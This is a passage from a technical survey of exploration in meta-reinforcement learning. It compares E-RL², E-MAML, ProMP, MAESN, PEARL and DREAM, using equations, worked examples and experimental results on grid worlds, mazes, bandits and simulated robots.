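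Masking can still help when both objectives favour the same behaviour. If the trial is extended to three episodes, searching is the best strategy under both RL² and E-RL². Suppose an agent that has found the hidden source returns to it with probability $p$ in each later episode, and otherwise uses the known source. Searching then returns $2(6+4p) = 12 + 8p$ on average. Staying returns 18 under RL², so RL² reinforces searching only if $p$ is above three-quarters. Under E-RL² staying returns 12, and searching is better for any $p$ above zero. Early in training, when $p$ might be one quarter, RL² would therefore discourage the best strategy, while E-RL² would reinforce it.

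### Krazy World and the mazes

To test E-MAML and E-RL², Stadie and colleagues built Krazy World, a grid with eight kinds of square whose rules an agent has to work out before it can do well. Each goal square gives +1 and lets the episode continue, while death squares end it. Others block the agent, make it slide, teleport it, restore its energy or open only with a key. The squares' colours and the effects of the agent's actions can change between tasks, and the agent sees only the 3×3 squares around itself. Human players scored an average of 2.7 per environment, compared with 1.2 for ordinary Q-learning after five million steps in each.

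The second test used mazes of 20 by 20 squares, with a random starting position and a penalty for hitting walls. In both tests, Stadie and colleagues trained the agents on 32 environments and scored them on 64 others. In each test environment, MAML and E-MAML took one gradient step, while RL² and E-RL² had three unscored exploration episodes followed by two scored ones.

| Method | Krazy World | Mazes |
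|---|---|---|
| RL² | poor, with high variance | solved some mazes sporadically |
| E-RL² | best final score, but the highest variance early on | solved many mazes |
| MAML | close to E-MAML in the end, but much slower | typically learned only to avoid walls |
| E-MAML | fastest gains over the first 10 million steps | solved some mazes sporadically |

In Krazy World, E-RL² overtook E-MAML after about 14 million steps. Stadie and colleagues saw RL² agents find one goal square and then stop exploring. They also counted the kinds of square each agent visited, its deaths and the goals it reached. E-MAML was the most consistent at trying every kind of square, and RL² tended to reach fewer goals. This is the most direct support for the view that E-MAML's extra term encourages exploration, although visiting many kinds of square is only a rough sign of learning the rules.

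MAML's late recovery suggests that in Krazy World the missing term affected the speed of learning more than the final result. The ranking was different in the mazes, where both recurrent methods did better than both gradient methods. Stadie and colleagues suspect that memory was more important there, an explanation unrelated to credit assignment.

The comparison between RL² and E-RL² favors E-RL², because it was trained for reward in the last two episodes, which is what the test measured, while RL² was trained for reward in all five. That probably doesn't explain why RL² reached only one goal square, though. Reaching more goals would have earned more reward in the same episode, so RL² seems to have done badly by its own objective too. This suggests that the outer loop was stuck on a mediocre strategy and that masking helped it escape.

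The evidence is also limited. One NeurIPS reviewer called the results minimal and asked how robust they were to each method's settings. Another asked why Stadie and colleagues had chosen three exploration episodes and two scored ones. Their paper gives no results for other splits, so it doesn't show how much the gain depends on that choice.

### How MAML and E-MAML distribute credit

*ProMP* (Rothfuss, Lee and colleagues, 2018) showed that, in theory, MAML's gradient already gives credit to the early episodes. MAML's update is an average over episodes produced by the initial policy, and changing the policy's weights changes which episodes it tends to produce. The original code left out this effect because the software treated the episodes as fixed when computing derivatives. Several groups pointed out the same error, according to *ES-MAML* (2019). Stadie and colleagues were therefore right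 that MAML as people used it gave no credit to exploration, though this was because of the coding error rather than MAML's theoretical gradient.

Rothfuss and colleagues then compared the credit in E-MAML with the credit in a correctly computed MAML. Write $g_{\text{in}} = R(\bar\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\bar\tau)$ for the step that an early episode suggests, and $g_{\text{out}} = R(\tau)\,\nabla_{\theta'} \log \pi_{\theta'}(\tau)$ for the direction that would improve the adapted policy. The two methods reinforce the early episode by

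$$\text{E-MAML:}\quad R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\bar\tau) \qquad\qquad \text{MAML:}\quad \alpha\,\big(g_{\text{in}}^\top g_{\text{out}}\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\bar\tau)$$

Rothfuss and colleagues also include a factor $\alpha$ in E-MAML's term that the derivation above doesn't produce. E-MAML credits an early episode based only on how well the adapted policy performs afterwards. The correct MAML term also gives the episode more credit if it suggested a large step in a direction that helps the adapted policy.

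On average the two nearly agree, as a short calculation shows. Let $V(\theta')$ be the expected return after adaptation. For a small step,

$$V(\theta + \alpha g_{\text{in}}) \approx V(\theta) + \alpha\, g_{\text{in}}^\top \nabla V(\theta)$$

E-MAML multiplies the early episode's gradient by a sample of this whole sum. $V(\theta)$ is the same for every early episode, so it cancels on average and leaves MAML's term, but it doesn't cancel in a single sample. If the return after adaptation is about 100 and a good early episode adds 1, E-MAML reinforces the good episode with a weight of 101 and a useless one with 100, so the outer loop needs many trials to detect the difference. Subtracting a baseline of about 100 would help a lot, but the value baseline is off in the settings Stadie and colleagues list for E-MAML.

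E-MAML also spreads credit across more episodes than the correct MAML term does. Suppose an agent collects three early episodes, only the second reaches a reward, and the update improves performance. E-MAML reinforces all three equally, while the correct MAML term reinforces only the second, because the others received no reward and didn't contribute to the update.

Rothfuss and colleagues illustrated this with an agent that must find which of four corners holds a reward and can detect the reward only when close to that corner. The agent had three gradient steps to adapt. With the original MAML code, it never learned to search and failed the task. With E-MAML, it took long but random paths and slightly missed the target after adapting. With Rothfuss and colleagues' own estimate of MAML's full gradient, it learned to visit each corner in turn and then went to the right one.

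### Correct credit can be too noisy to use

Restoring MAML's missing credit is harder than it sounds. The outer loop has to differentiate through a gradient step, which requires the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of expected return. Rothfuss and colleagues split it into three parts, one of which appears twice:

$$\nabla_\theta^2\,\mathbb{E}[R(\bar\tau)] = H_{\text{curve}} + H_{\text{sample}} + H_{\text{later}} + H_{\text{later}}^\top$$

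The original program computed only $H_{\text{curve}}$, which describes the curvature of the log-probabilities of the sampled actions. $H_{\text{sample}}$ reflects how the weights change the chance of sampling each action, scaled by the reward that follows it. $H_{\text{later}}$ reflects how the weights change an action's value by changing the behaviour that follows it. The estimate of $H_{\text{later}}$ uses three nested sums over the episode, so chance events anywhere in the episode add noise.

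An earlier estimator, DiCE, includes all the parts and is unbiased. Low variance curvature (LVC), the alternative from Rothfuss and colleagues, keeps only $H_{\text{curve}}$ and $H_{\text{sample}}$. This makes it slightly biased, although under certain conditions the missing part vanishes as the weights approach a local optimum. In three simulated robot environments, the relative standard deviation of the gradient was on average 60% higher with DiCE than with LVC.

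In tests on six simulated locomotion tasks with the same simple outer optimiser, LVC did best. Noise made DiCE learn more slowly than all the other estimators, including the original MAML code, which gives early episodes no credit. An exact but noisy gradient can thus be worse in practice than one that omits credit for exploration.

The full ProMP method combines LVC with limits on how far each update can change the policy, before and after adaptation. These limits let the outer loop take several steps on the same data. ProMP outperformed MAML and E-MAML on all six tasks. E-MAML did about as well as MAML, which Rothfuss and colleagues take as evidence that E-MAML's credit assignment is ineffective.

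Locomotion is a poor test of that claim, however. A simulated animal can tell from its rewards within a few steps whether it should run forwards or backwards, so it has little to explore. Stadie and colleagues had already complained about one such task, half-cheetah, a simulated runner that Rothfuss and colleagues also used. They note that an agent can learn it in a few gradient steps from a random start, and add, "Stop using half-cheetah." The corner experiment is better evidence about exploration, but it is a single small task.

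Later results on a similar corner task are less clear-cut. In *Unifying Gradient Estimators for Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021), MAML and E-MAML both learned quickly at first and then became unstable. ProMP had lower variance but introduced bias, and a variant with a different estimate of the Hessian did slightly better and trained more stably. *ES-MAML* adds that the size of LVC's bias is unknown, and that noise in the Hessian remains a problem even with the improved methods.

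Gurumurthy, Kumar and Sycara (2019), in *MAME*, raise a problem that a better estimator would not solve. Suppose the goal lies somewhere on a semicircle. The best early policy searches the whole arc, and the best later policy goes straight to the goal. MAML, E-MAML and ProMP all require a few gradient steps to change one set of weights from the first policy to the second, which may be impossible however well the outer loop assigns credit. The agent in the corner experiment made such a change in three steps, so the difficulty depends on the task.

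The formula for $g_{\text{in}}$ shows a related limit. An early episode that visits an empty corner has a return of zero, so without a baseline it contributes nothing to the gradient. The agent has ruled out a corner but cannot use that fact, whereas an RL² network could store it in its hidden state. Gurumurthy and colleagues therefore replace the policy gradient inside the trial with a prediction task, such as predicting the reward in each state. The agent then learns from an empty corner whenever it had predicted a reward there. They also train a separate policy to collect the data.

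### Does masking make rewards too sparse?

E-RL² avoids second derivatives but discards the reward from exploration episodes. With three exploration episodes and two scored ones, the outer loop ignores the reward from three-fifths of the agent's experience. Beck and colleagues note that masking this reward makes the signal sparser, but that it may help where plentiful immediate reward keeps the agent from exploring.

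The loss is most serious at the start of training. A random agent scores about 0.05 in Krazy World. If that is its reward per episode, it earns 0.25 on average over a five-episode trial, and E-RL² counts only 0.1 of that. Most trials then contain no counted reward and give the outer loop almost no learning signal. This may partly explain E-RL²'s high variance early in training, although Stadie and colleagues don't test this.

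Meta-training can fail on tasks where reward is already rare. *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) reports that an agent trained on sparse reward alone with PEARL, a method that infers the task from the agent's experience, learned no useful strategy and seemed to move at random near its starting point. *MELD* (2020) notes that to learn how to explore a new task, an agent "must first explore effectively during meta-training". Masking makes this harder, because a reward found by chance in an exploration episode no longer counts unless the agent repeats or uses the discovery later.

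The usual remedies add signal:

- *MELD* assumes a laboratory with instruments that can measure progress towards the goal, and uses them to reward the agent in training. The agent itself receives only the sparse reward as input, as it will after training. It learned to visit different buttons systematically until it found the right one.
- *Hindsight Task Relabelling* reuses failed attempts as if they came from a different task, one in which they would have succeeded. PEARL then adapted as well as it did after training on a hand-designed, frequent reward.
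- *MetaCURE* (2020) rewards the agent for gaining information about the current task.

All of these remedies are compatible with masking. A designer could mask task reward in the exploration episodes and add one of the other signals there.

The importance of the objection depends on what the agent would earn in its exploration episodes. In the hidden-source task, it can always earn 6 by not searching, so discarding this reward helps because it would train the agent not to search. If an agent earns nothing until it has explored, the exploration episodes contain no reward to mask, and E-RL² behaves like RL². Masking does harm between these cases, when early rewards are rare and reaching them teaches skills the agent needs later, as when it finds a goal square in the first episode of Krazy World. The agent can still learn such skills from the scored episodes, because the same network acts in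 every episode, but it gets fewer chances.

### What masking cannot repair

*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) claims that E-RL² "mostly prevents the collapse" of RL² into greedy behaviour. The results in Krazy World and the mazes are too narrow to support such a general claim, and masking leaves several problems unsolved.

One drawback of E-RL² is that it makes credit less specific. Under RL², actions in the first episode differ in return because different rewards follow them. Under E-RL² without discounting, every action in every exploration episode has the same return, which is the total reward from the scored episodes. With three exploration episodes of 100 steps, that applies to 300 actions. A good baseline can help, since the predicted return should jump at the step where the agent learns something important, but the baseline first has to learn to recognise such steps.

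A NeurIPS reviewer noticed that if the discount runs through the exploration episodes, the agent can increase its return by ending them early. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, three episodes of 100 steps reduce the first scored reward to about 5% of its value, while three episodes of 10 steps leave 74%. In Krazy World, an agent could end an episode early by walking onto a death square, and under the mask it would lose no reward by doing so. Stadie and colleagues report no such behaviour, and their methods did better overall on a set of measures that included deaths. The reviewer suggested making the discount independent of the length of exploration, and starting the scored phase with a fresh episode so that the agent can't prepare an easy reward for itself during exploration.

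The mask also removes real losses from the training objective. Beck and colleagues note that a free exploration period allows more risk-taking, and that training resources are wasted when the risks materialise. For a robot in a kitchen, the damage would be worse than wasted resources. In the two-episode version of the hidden-source task, an agent trained by E-RL² searches and earns 10, although it could have earned 12. If early reward matters to the user, E-RL² solves a different problem from the user's. The designer also has to fix the number of exploration episodes in advance, so the agent can't use reward to learn when to stop exploring.

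E-RL² removes the penalty for exploring in the first episode but doesn't reward exploration. An agent that stands still for that whole episode isn't penalized either. Any preference for exploring still has to come from higher reward later, which requires an agent that can use what it finds. In the three-episode example, the advantage of searching was $8p$, which is zero for an agent that never returns to the hidden source. Liu and colleagues later found that E-RL² failed on tasks with buses and a map, where an agent has to learn what its discoveries mean before it can use them to get more reward.

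## The view that policies lack coherent randomness: MAESN and posterior sampling

An outer loop can reinforce a good search only if the agent happens to carry one out. E-MAML and E-RL² change how much credit an exploration episode gets, but useful exploration may be so rare that there is none to credit. Gupta, Mendonca and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning of Structured Exploration Strategies*, attribute this to the kind of randomness that agents use. Most policies randomize each step independently, so the agent keeps changing what it explores.

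### Noise that cancels out

Suppose a robot has to drive to one of eight goals, each 50 metres away in a different direction. It doesn't know which goal is right, gets a reward only on reaching it, and can drive one metre per step for 100 steps. If it picks a new random direction at every step, its moves mostly cancel out, and it ends up about 10 metres from where it started ($\sqrt{100}$). Its chance of getting 50 metres away is far below one in a billion. A robot that picks one of the eight directions at the start and keeps to it reaches the right goal in one episode out of eight.

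The wandering robot earns no reward in practically every episode, so its returns are zero and so is the policy gradient. Assigning credit over a longer span, masking early rewards or adding MAML's missing term would not help, because each changes how the outer loop distributes credit for reward, and there is no reward here. Gupta and colleagues write about the limits on what a policy can represent rather than about credit, but this consequence for credit follows directly.

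Simply reducing the noise doesn't help. A robot that always drives straight to the third goal is coherent but never tries the other seven. With continuous actions, the usual policy is a bell curve around one preferred action, so it can't sample both hard left and hard right while avoiding the actions in between.

A recurrent agent could instead use its memory to visit the goals in a fixed order, one per episode, without any randomness. It would need 4.5 episodes on average to reach the right goal, while an agent that chose at random each time would need 8. Gupta and colleagues accept that some recurrent networks could in principle behave consistently over time, but found that current methods fell short. Their diagnosis therefore fits MAML best. A MAML agent collects its early episodes with the same weights and no memory of the previous episode, so in a predictable environment only randomness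 can make those episodes differ.

### How MAESN works

MAESN ("model agnostic exploration with structured noise") extends MAML with a random input $z$ that the agent draws once per episode. This input is a short list of numbers, called a latent variable because it gets its meaning from training. The policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s, z)$ still samples an action at every step, but $z$ stays fixed throughout the episode, so it can determine which way the robot drives.

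1. The training program gives each training task $i$ its own normal distribution over $z$, with mean $\mu_i$ and spread $\sigma_i$.
2. At the start of each episode of task $i$, the agent draws a $z$ from this distribution, and it keeps that $z$ until the episode ends.
3. An inner policy-gradient step moves the distribution towards values of $z$ that earned more reward: $\mu_i' = \mu_i + \alpha\,\nabla_{\mu_i}\mathbb{E}[R_i]$, and likewise for $\sigma_i$.
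4. The agent runs new episodes of the same task, drawing $z$ from the adjusted distribution.
5. The outer loop changes $\theta$ and all the $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ to increase the reward of these new episodes, minus a penalty:

$$\max_{\theta,\,\mu_i,\,\sigma_i}\; \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_i',\,\sigma_i')}\big[R_i\big] \;-\; \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu_i,\sigma_i)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

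The penalty $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a starting distribution is from a standard Gaussian, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a single number it equals $\tfrac12(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$, which is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The penalty keeps the training tasks' starting distributions close to the standard Gaussian, so on a new task, which has no $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ of its own, the agent can start from the standard Gaussian and adapt by the same gradient step.

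The penalty reduces reward only slightly, because the objective counts only the episodes after the inner step. Gupta and colleagues found that the starting distributions ended up close to the standard Gaussian. In their plots for a robot hand that pushes blocks, the distributions for different tasks nearly coincided before the inner step and were separate after it. The policy weights $\theta$ stay fixed during the inner step. Gupta and colleagues also tried adjusting them, but this made training harder and didn't improve adaptation.

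Drawing $z$ once also simplifies credit assignment within the trial. The inner gradient for the mean is the return times $(z-\mu)/\sigma^2$. Suppose $z$ is a single number, with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$. In one episode the agent draws 1.2, drives to the goal and gets a return of 10. In another it draws −0.8 and gets a return of 0. The average gradient is $(10 \times 1.2 + 0)/2 = 6$, so a step size of 0.1 moves the mean to 0.6, towards the draw that worked. An ordinary policy gradient would credit the same return to a hundred separately drawn actions, few of which made any difference by themselves.

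### Blocks, wheels and legs

Gupta and colleagues tested MAESN on three families of simulated tasks, with 100 training tasks in each. They measured adaptation on 100 further tasks, where the reward was constant and uninformative until the robot or the block was close to the goal. The baselines included MAML, RL², a latent-variable policy trained without the inner gradient step, and several methods that learned each task from scratch. One of these, VIME, adds a bonus for gaining information about how the environment works.

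| Family | What the agent has to find out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Block pushing | which of several blocks it must push to the goal | learning from scratch came close to MAESN in the end, but more slowly |
| Wheeled robot | where the goal is | MAESN learned faster and reached a higher reward than learning from scratch |
| Four-legged robot | where the goal is, with a body that moves only if the legs work together | only MAESN adapted effectively |

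MAML and RL² explored less effectively than MAESN, and on many tasks, learning from scratch eventually did about as well as these earlier meta-learning methods. The latent-variable policy without the inner step did reasonably well but had little room to improve once it had identified a good $z$.

To check that the agent used $z$ to explore, Gupta and colleagues ran the four-legged robot with $z$ held fixed. It still moved somewhat randomly, but over a much smaller area than when it drew a new $z$ for each episode. They also gave MAML learned step sizes and an extra adjustable input that resembled $z$ but wasn't random. This improved MAML, but it still performed worse than MAESN, which suggests that the randomness also mattered.

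These tasks suit MAESN. A robot that pushes a randomly chosen block to the goal finds out whether that is the right block, and earns the reward if it is. The best way to explore is therefore to attempt the possible versions of the task one after another, as a policy with a different $z$ for each version does.

### Dense rewards in training

During meta-training, all the meta-learning methods received a much more helpful reward, equal to minus the distance between the robot or block and the goal. Every step towards the goal immediately raised this dense reward. Gupta and colleagues explain that tasks too hard to learn from scratch would also be too hard to solve during meta-training. They mention very large samples or temporary exploration bonuses as alternatives, but didn't test either in place of the dense reward.

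The experiments therefore don't test the hardest credit problem, in which an agent searches for a long time without reward and the outer loop has to connect that search with a reward much later. They show that exploration learned with frequent rewards can still work when rewards become rare, which is useful if the designer can measure distances during training. The results leave open whether coherent randomness lets an outer loop learn to explore from rare rewards alone.

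The dense reward also makes it unclear why MAESN explores so widely. A robot that can read its distance from the goal doesn't need to search. But the penalty makes all training tasks start from nearly the same distribution of $z$, and one gradient step has to lead from there to any of 100 goals. This is easiest if different values of $z$ already lead to different places. Wide exploration may then be a by-product of making the policy easy to adapt, rather than something the outer loop reinforced because it led to discoveries.

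RL² may have been at a particular disadvantage because its network receives the reward as an input. If this was the dense reward, the network could infer the goal's direction from the first few steps and would never have had to learn to search. The constant reward in the test would then have given it no information about where the goal was. Gupta and colleagues don't state which reward the network received, so it's unclear how much of its poor performance came from a lack of coherent randomness.

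Task descriptions can make it possible to train on sparse rewards. Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference*, used only sparse rewards in tasks where a rolling ball or a four-legged robot had to find a target on a semicircle. Part of their agent's network learned to predict a description of the task, such as the target's location, from what the agent had seen so far. The true description was available during training, so these predictions could be corrected directly. The agent did not draw a $z$ once per episode. It outperformed all the agents trained without such descriptions. The descriptions therefore partly replaced the dense reward used to train MAESN.

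### PEARL: acting on a guess

*Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) introduced PEARL. Like MAESN, PEARL uses a random input that lasts for an episode, but it replaces MAESN's gradient step with a learned belief about the task. The agent samples a guess from this belief, acts on it for a whole episode, and then updates the belief. This amounts to Thompson sampling, which is usually called posterior sampling in tasks with many steps.

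A network reads each transition the agent has seen, meaning a state, an action, the reward and the next state. For each one it outputs a bell curve over $z$ with mean $m_n$ and variance $v_n$. PEARL multiplies these curves together, which gives another bell curve:

$$\frac{1}{v} = \sum_n \frac{1}{v_n}, \qquad m = v \sum_n \frac{m_n}{v_n}$$

If four transitions each have a variance of 1, their combined variance is 1/4, so the belief narrows as evidence accumulates. The network can assign a large variance to an uninformative transition, which then has little effect on the belief. The order of the transitions doesn't matter, because a task's rules stay the same throughout the trial. On a new task, the agent draws its first $z$ from a standard Gaussian and each later one from the updated belief.

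Training needs no gradient step within the trial. PEARL learns a value function $Q(s,a,z)$, which estimates future reward given the state, the action and the guess, and trains the belief network to make these estimates accurate. A penalty like MAESN's keeps the belief from storing irrelevant detail. PEARL can train its value function on old data, so it needed 20 to 100 times less experience in meta-training than earlier methods on six locomotion benchmarks. Most of these benchmarks involve little exploration, though, so this efficiency isn't evidence that PEARL explores well.

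Rakelly and colleagues tested exploration separately, with a point robot that had to find a goal on a semicircle and received a reward only when close to it. They used 100 goals for training and 100 others for testing. PEARL began to adapt after five episodes on average. It scored higher than MAESN after adapting, and needed about a million steps of meta-training, compared with about 100 million for MAESN. Here too, however, both methods received dense reward during meta-training. Rakelly and colleagues say that meta-training with sparse reward would have meant "solving many sparse reward tasks from scratch".

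They also trained a version of PEARL that used a single best estimate of $z$ instead of a random draw. Its only remaining randomness was the step-by-step noise in the actions, and it failed to solve the navigation task. This is cleaner evidence for Gupta and colleagues' diagnosis than the comparison with RL², because most of the method stayed the same. The evidence applies to agents that act on one estimate at a time, though, and an agent that also tracked how uncertain its estimate was might search systematically without a random draw.

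*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) illustrates why the agent has to keep its guess for a whole episode. In its example, an agent can walk along a chain of states to a final state whose reward is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent has a reason to go there only if it guesses that the reward is +1. If it samples a guess once and keeps it, it walks to the end half the time. If it samples a new guess at every step, and one step in the wrong direction ruins the attempt, it completes a ten-step chain only once in 1,024 attempts on average.

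PEARL's value function counts reward only within the current episode, so an action gets no credit for reward in later ones. The agent explores because its guesses about the task vary. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) takes this idea further. If the designer already has an expert policy for each training task, a network can learn Thompson sampling by predicting the expert's action from the history so far. The training signal is then the error of each prediction, so the outer loop doesn't have to trace later reward back to exploratory actions.

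### Behaviour that no guess produces

With this shortcut, the agent can explore only by doing things that would be sensible if it already knew the task. Suppose a map near the robot's starting point shows which of the eight goals is the right one. A robot that already knows the right goal drives straight there, because stopping at the map would take time and earn no reward. If the map lies off all eight routes, none of the policies for the eight goals visits it. A Thompson sampler always follows one of these policies, so it reads the map only by accident. It needs 4.5 episodes on average to find the right goal even if it never repeats a guess, while a robot that reads the map in its first episode reaches the goal in its second.

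More training makes this worse, because any detour reduces the reward of a policy that already knows its goal. Credit from later episodes could make the detour worthwhile, but the agent would then no longer be acting as if its guess were true. Liu and colleagues make the general point that Thompson sampling "cannot represent exploration behaviors that are different from exploitation". For the same reason, Thompson sampling never pulled the informative arm in Wang and colleagues' bandit. (PEARL only approximates Thompson sampling, because its $z$ doesn't have to stand for one particular task. But its training gives the agent no reason to gather information for later episodes.)

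Posterior sampling can be slow even without a map. Humplik and colleagues ran PEARL's released code on its own semicircle task. PEARL went to a single point in each episode until it reached the goal, while their agent covered as much of the semicircle as it could and didn't return to parts it had already searched. Beck and colleagues describe a robot chef looking for a stove along a curved counter. The best search follows the counter and continues in the next episode from where it stopped, but a posterior sampler walks from its starting position to a different point in each episode.

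In *VariBAD*, Zintgraf and colleagues compared Bayes-optimal exploration with posterior sampling in a grid of 25 squares with an unknown goal and 15 steps per episode. The Bayes-optimal agent did as well from the second episode as an agent that knew where the goal was, whereas posterior sampling needed six episodes. On simulated running tasks, PEARL performed well only from the third episode, while VariBAD and RL² adapted during the first. PEARL wasn't designed to do well in its first episode, so this comparison matters mainly when early reward is important.

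Thompson sampling also ignores how much of the trial is left. Suppose an agent can earn a reward of 6 from a known source, or 10 from a hidden one that is equally likely to be in any of five places, with time to try one place per episode. A Thompson sampler guesses a place and acts as if the guess were correct, so it expects 10 and goes there. The expected reward is actually $10/5 = 2$. In the last episode of a trial, the agent can't use what it learns later, so it should take the 6, but a Thompson sampler still tries one of the five places.

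### What later methods kept

VariBAD and similar methods kept the latent variable but stopped sampling from it to choose actions. VariBAD's policy receives the mean and variance of its belief, so it can respond to the uncertainty itself, for instance by sweeping past several squares that might hold the goal. When Zintgraf and colleagues switched off all randomness in the actions in the grid, the agent still searched square by square until it found the goal. So an agent with memory and a good belief doesn't have to explore randomly. In early experiments, Humplik and colleagues also tried giving their policy samples from the belief, and they report that this did worse but give no figures.

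This choice brings back the credit assignment problem. A policy conditioned on the whole belief can represent a detour to a map, but the outer loop has to learn from later reward that the detour is worth taking. PEARL avoids that step by learning only behaviour that earns reward within a single episode. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning by Tracking Task Non-stationarity* (2021) presents both options. One policy receives a belief about the task and learns to balance gathering information against earning reward. The other is given the true task during training, which makes training an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, and uses Thompson sampling when the task is unknown.

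Research on bandits is similarly divided. *Meta-Thompson Sampling* (2021) keeps Thompson sampling as the exploration rule and learns only its prior, the belief an agent starts with, from a series of earlier bandits. *Policy Gradient Optimization of Thompson Sampling Policies* (2020) argues that Thompson sampling "is not itself an optimal policy", however good the prior. It proposes searching among policies of a similar form for the one with the highest average reward. This search may also help when the assumed model of the task is wrong.

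Acting on the whole belief has generally done better than sampling from it when researchers have compared exploration directly. *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration* (2020), which trains a version of VariBAD on previously collected data, reports significantly better exploration than methods based on Thompson sampling. But PEARL is still used, for example in *Memory Sequence Length of Data Sampling Impacts the Adaptation of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2024), where it represents Thompson sampling. The case for belief-based policies also rests partly on small problems, and *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* notes that nobody has shown VariBAD to be Bayes-optimal on more complex sets of tasks.

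## The view that exploration and exploitation block each other's learning: DREAM

A policy that acts on its whole belief about the task can learn to make a detour to a map, but only if training reinforces the detour. Liu and colleagues argue that reward from later episodes often fails to do this, because early in training the agent can't yet use the information on the map. Their method, DREAM, trains exploration and exploitation on separate signals, so that learning one doesn't depend on having already learned the other.

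### The circular dependence

Liu and colleagues train for the final-episode objective, with a single exploration episode:

$$\mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}_{\mu,\,\tau^{\text{exp}}}\big[V^{\text{task}}(\tau^{\text{exp}};\mu)\big]$$

Here $\mu$ is the task, $\tau^{\text{exp}}$ is the record of the exploration episode, and $V^{\text{task}}$ is the return the agent then obtains using that record. End-to-end training evaluates exploration only by $V^{\text{task}}$, which depends as much on the agent's skill as on the information it found.

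A robot chef in an unfamiliar kitchen has to find the ingredients before it can cook. If it searches the cupboards and finds the flour but can't yet cook, the meal fails just as it would have without the search, so the outer loop gets no signal to reinforce searching. But if the robot never finds the flour, it can't practise cooking with it.

The signal can even discourage good exploration. Suppose the agent has learned a mediocre routine that works without any information. A good search then puts it in a situation it hasn't learned to handle, and it earns less than usual. The outer loop then makes good searches rarer, which leaves the agent with fewer of the records it needs to learn exploitation.

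Neither masking early reward, as E-RL² does, nor coherent randomness resolves this circular dependency. With masking, searching still has no advantage for an agent that can't use what it finds. With coherent randomness, an agent may occasionally search very well by chance, but the outer loop fails to assign credit to that search.

### A bandit with eight actions

To isolate the effect, Liu and colleagues use a bandit with one pull per episode and two episodes per trial. With eight actions there are eight equally likely tasks. In the exploration episode, action 8 reveals the task and the other seven reveal nothing. In the exploitation episode, a different action earns a reward of 1 in each task, and the rest earn 0. An agent that starts with action 8 can earn 1 every time, while one that starts with any other action has to guess and earns 1/8 on average.

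The agent learns by Q-learning with a table in place of a network. In the RL² version, the value of an exploratory action is the best exploitation value the agent knows of after it:

$$\hat Q^{\text{exp}}(a) \leftarrow \max_{a'} \hat Q^{\text{task}}(\tau_a^{\text{exp}}, a')$$

After an uninformative action, the agent needs to learn only one list of eight exploitation values, each of which settles near 1/8. After action 8, it needs to learn a separate list for each task it might see, for a total of 64 values. Eight of these are worth 1, and all 64 start at 0. The agent therefore has more to learn about exploitation after action 8 before that action leads to higher reward.

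In the DREAM version, the agent's training program knows the task and asks how well the exploration record identifies it:

$$\hat Q^{\text{exp}}(a) \leftarrow \log \hat q(\mu \mid \tau_a^{\text{exp}})$$

where $\hat q$ is simply the fraction of past trials with that record in which the task was $\mu$. The agent doesn't have to earn anything for this value to be right.

| Method and experience so far | Value of action 8 | Value of another action |
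|---|---|---|
| RL², rewarded response found for none of the tasks | 0 | about 0.125 |
| RL², found for one task | 0.125 | about 0.125 |
| RL², found for two tasks | 0.25 | about 0.125 |
| RL², found for all eight tasks | 1 | about 0.125 |
| DREAM, every action tried once | 0 | 0 |
| DREAM, every action tried in two different tasks | 0 | −0.69 |
| DREAM, every action tried in many tasks | 0 | −2.08 |

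The RL² rows apply once the other actions' estimates have settled. Before then, those estimates are often too high, because each is the maximum of eight noisy averages and one lucky guess can set an average to 1. Action 8 therefore looks like the worst choice for some time. An agent that chooses at random with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate pulls action 8 only once in $8/\epsilon$ trials, or once in 80 if $\epsilon$ is 0.1. Each time, it still has to choose the rewarded response for that task.

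If actions are purely random, the chance that a trial has a given task, action 8 and the rewarded response is $1/512$. Seeing this combination for all eight tasks takes about 1,390 trials on average. DREAM needs one trial with action 8 and, for each of the other actions, trials in two different tasks, which takes about 36 trials.

Liu and colleagues prove a general version with episodes of $H$ steps, in which one particular sequence of actions reveals the task. With $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions and $|\mathcal{M}|$ tasks, the expected numbers of trials before the exploration policy is sure to stay optimal are

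$$\text{DREAM: } O\big(|\mathcal{A}|^H \log |\mathcal{A}|^H\big) \qquad \text{RL²: } \Omega\big(|\mathcal{A}|^{2H}\,|\mathcal{M}| \log |\mathcal{A}|^H\big)$$

The gap is a factor of at least $|\mathcal{A}|^H|\mathcal{M}|$, up to a constant. With eight actions, two steps and the 64 tasks that the construction requires, this is 4,096. The proof assumes tabular learning, deterministic dynamics, equally likely tasks and uniformly random actions. In simulations with less randomness, DREAM learned even faster and RL² learned more slowly.

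The proof measures only how long each method takes to learn to explore. RL² counts as finished only when chance rewards can no longer put another action back ahead of action 8, although action 8 may take the lead earlier. DREAM counts as finished once it explores well, even if it can't yet exploit. With eight actions, DREAM needs about 174 further trials of random guessing to find the rewarded response for all eight tasks, so it learns the full strategy in about 210 trials, against 1,390 for RL². DREAM is still much faster, but by a factor of about seven rather than the 38 for exploration alone. It also gets the task's label in training, which RL² does not.

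### How DREAM separates the two

DREAM relies on a task ID, a label such as "kitchen 17" that is available only during training. The label doesn't describe the kitchen, but an agent that trains in kitchen 17 often enough can learn what to do there without exploring it. The agent can therefore learn to exploit before it has learned to explore well.

An encoder turns the label into a short list of numbers $z$. In Liu and colleagues' implementation, it computes a point $f_\psi(\mu)$ for each task and adds a little noise:

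$$F_\psi(z \mid \mu) = \mathcal{N}\big(f_\psi(\mu),\, \rho^2 I\big)$$

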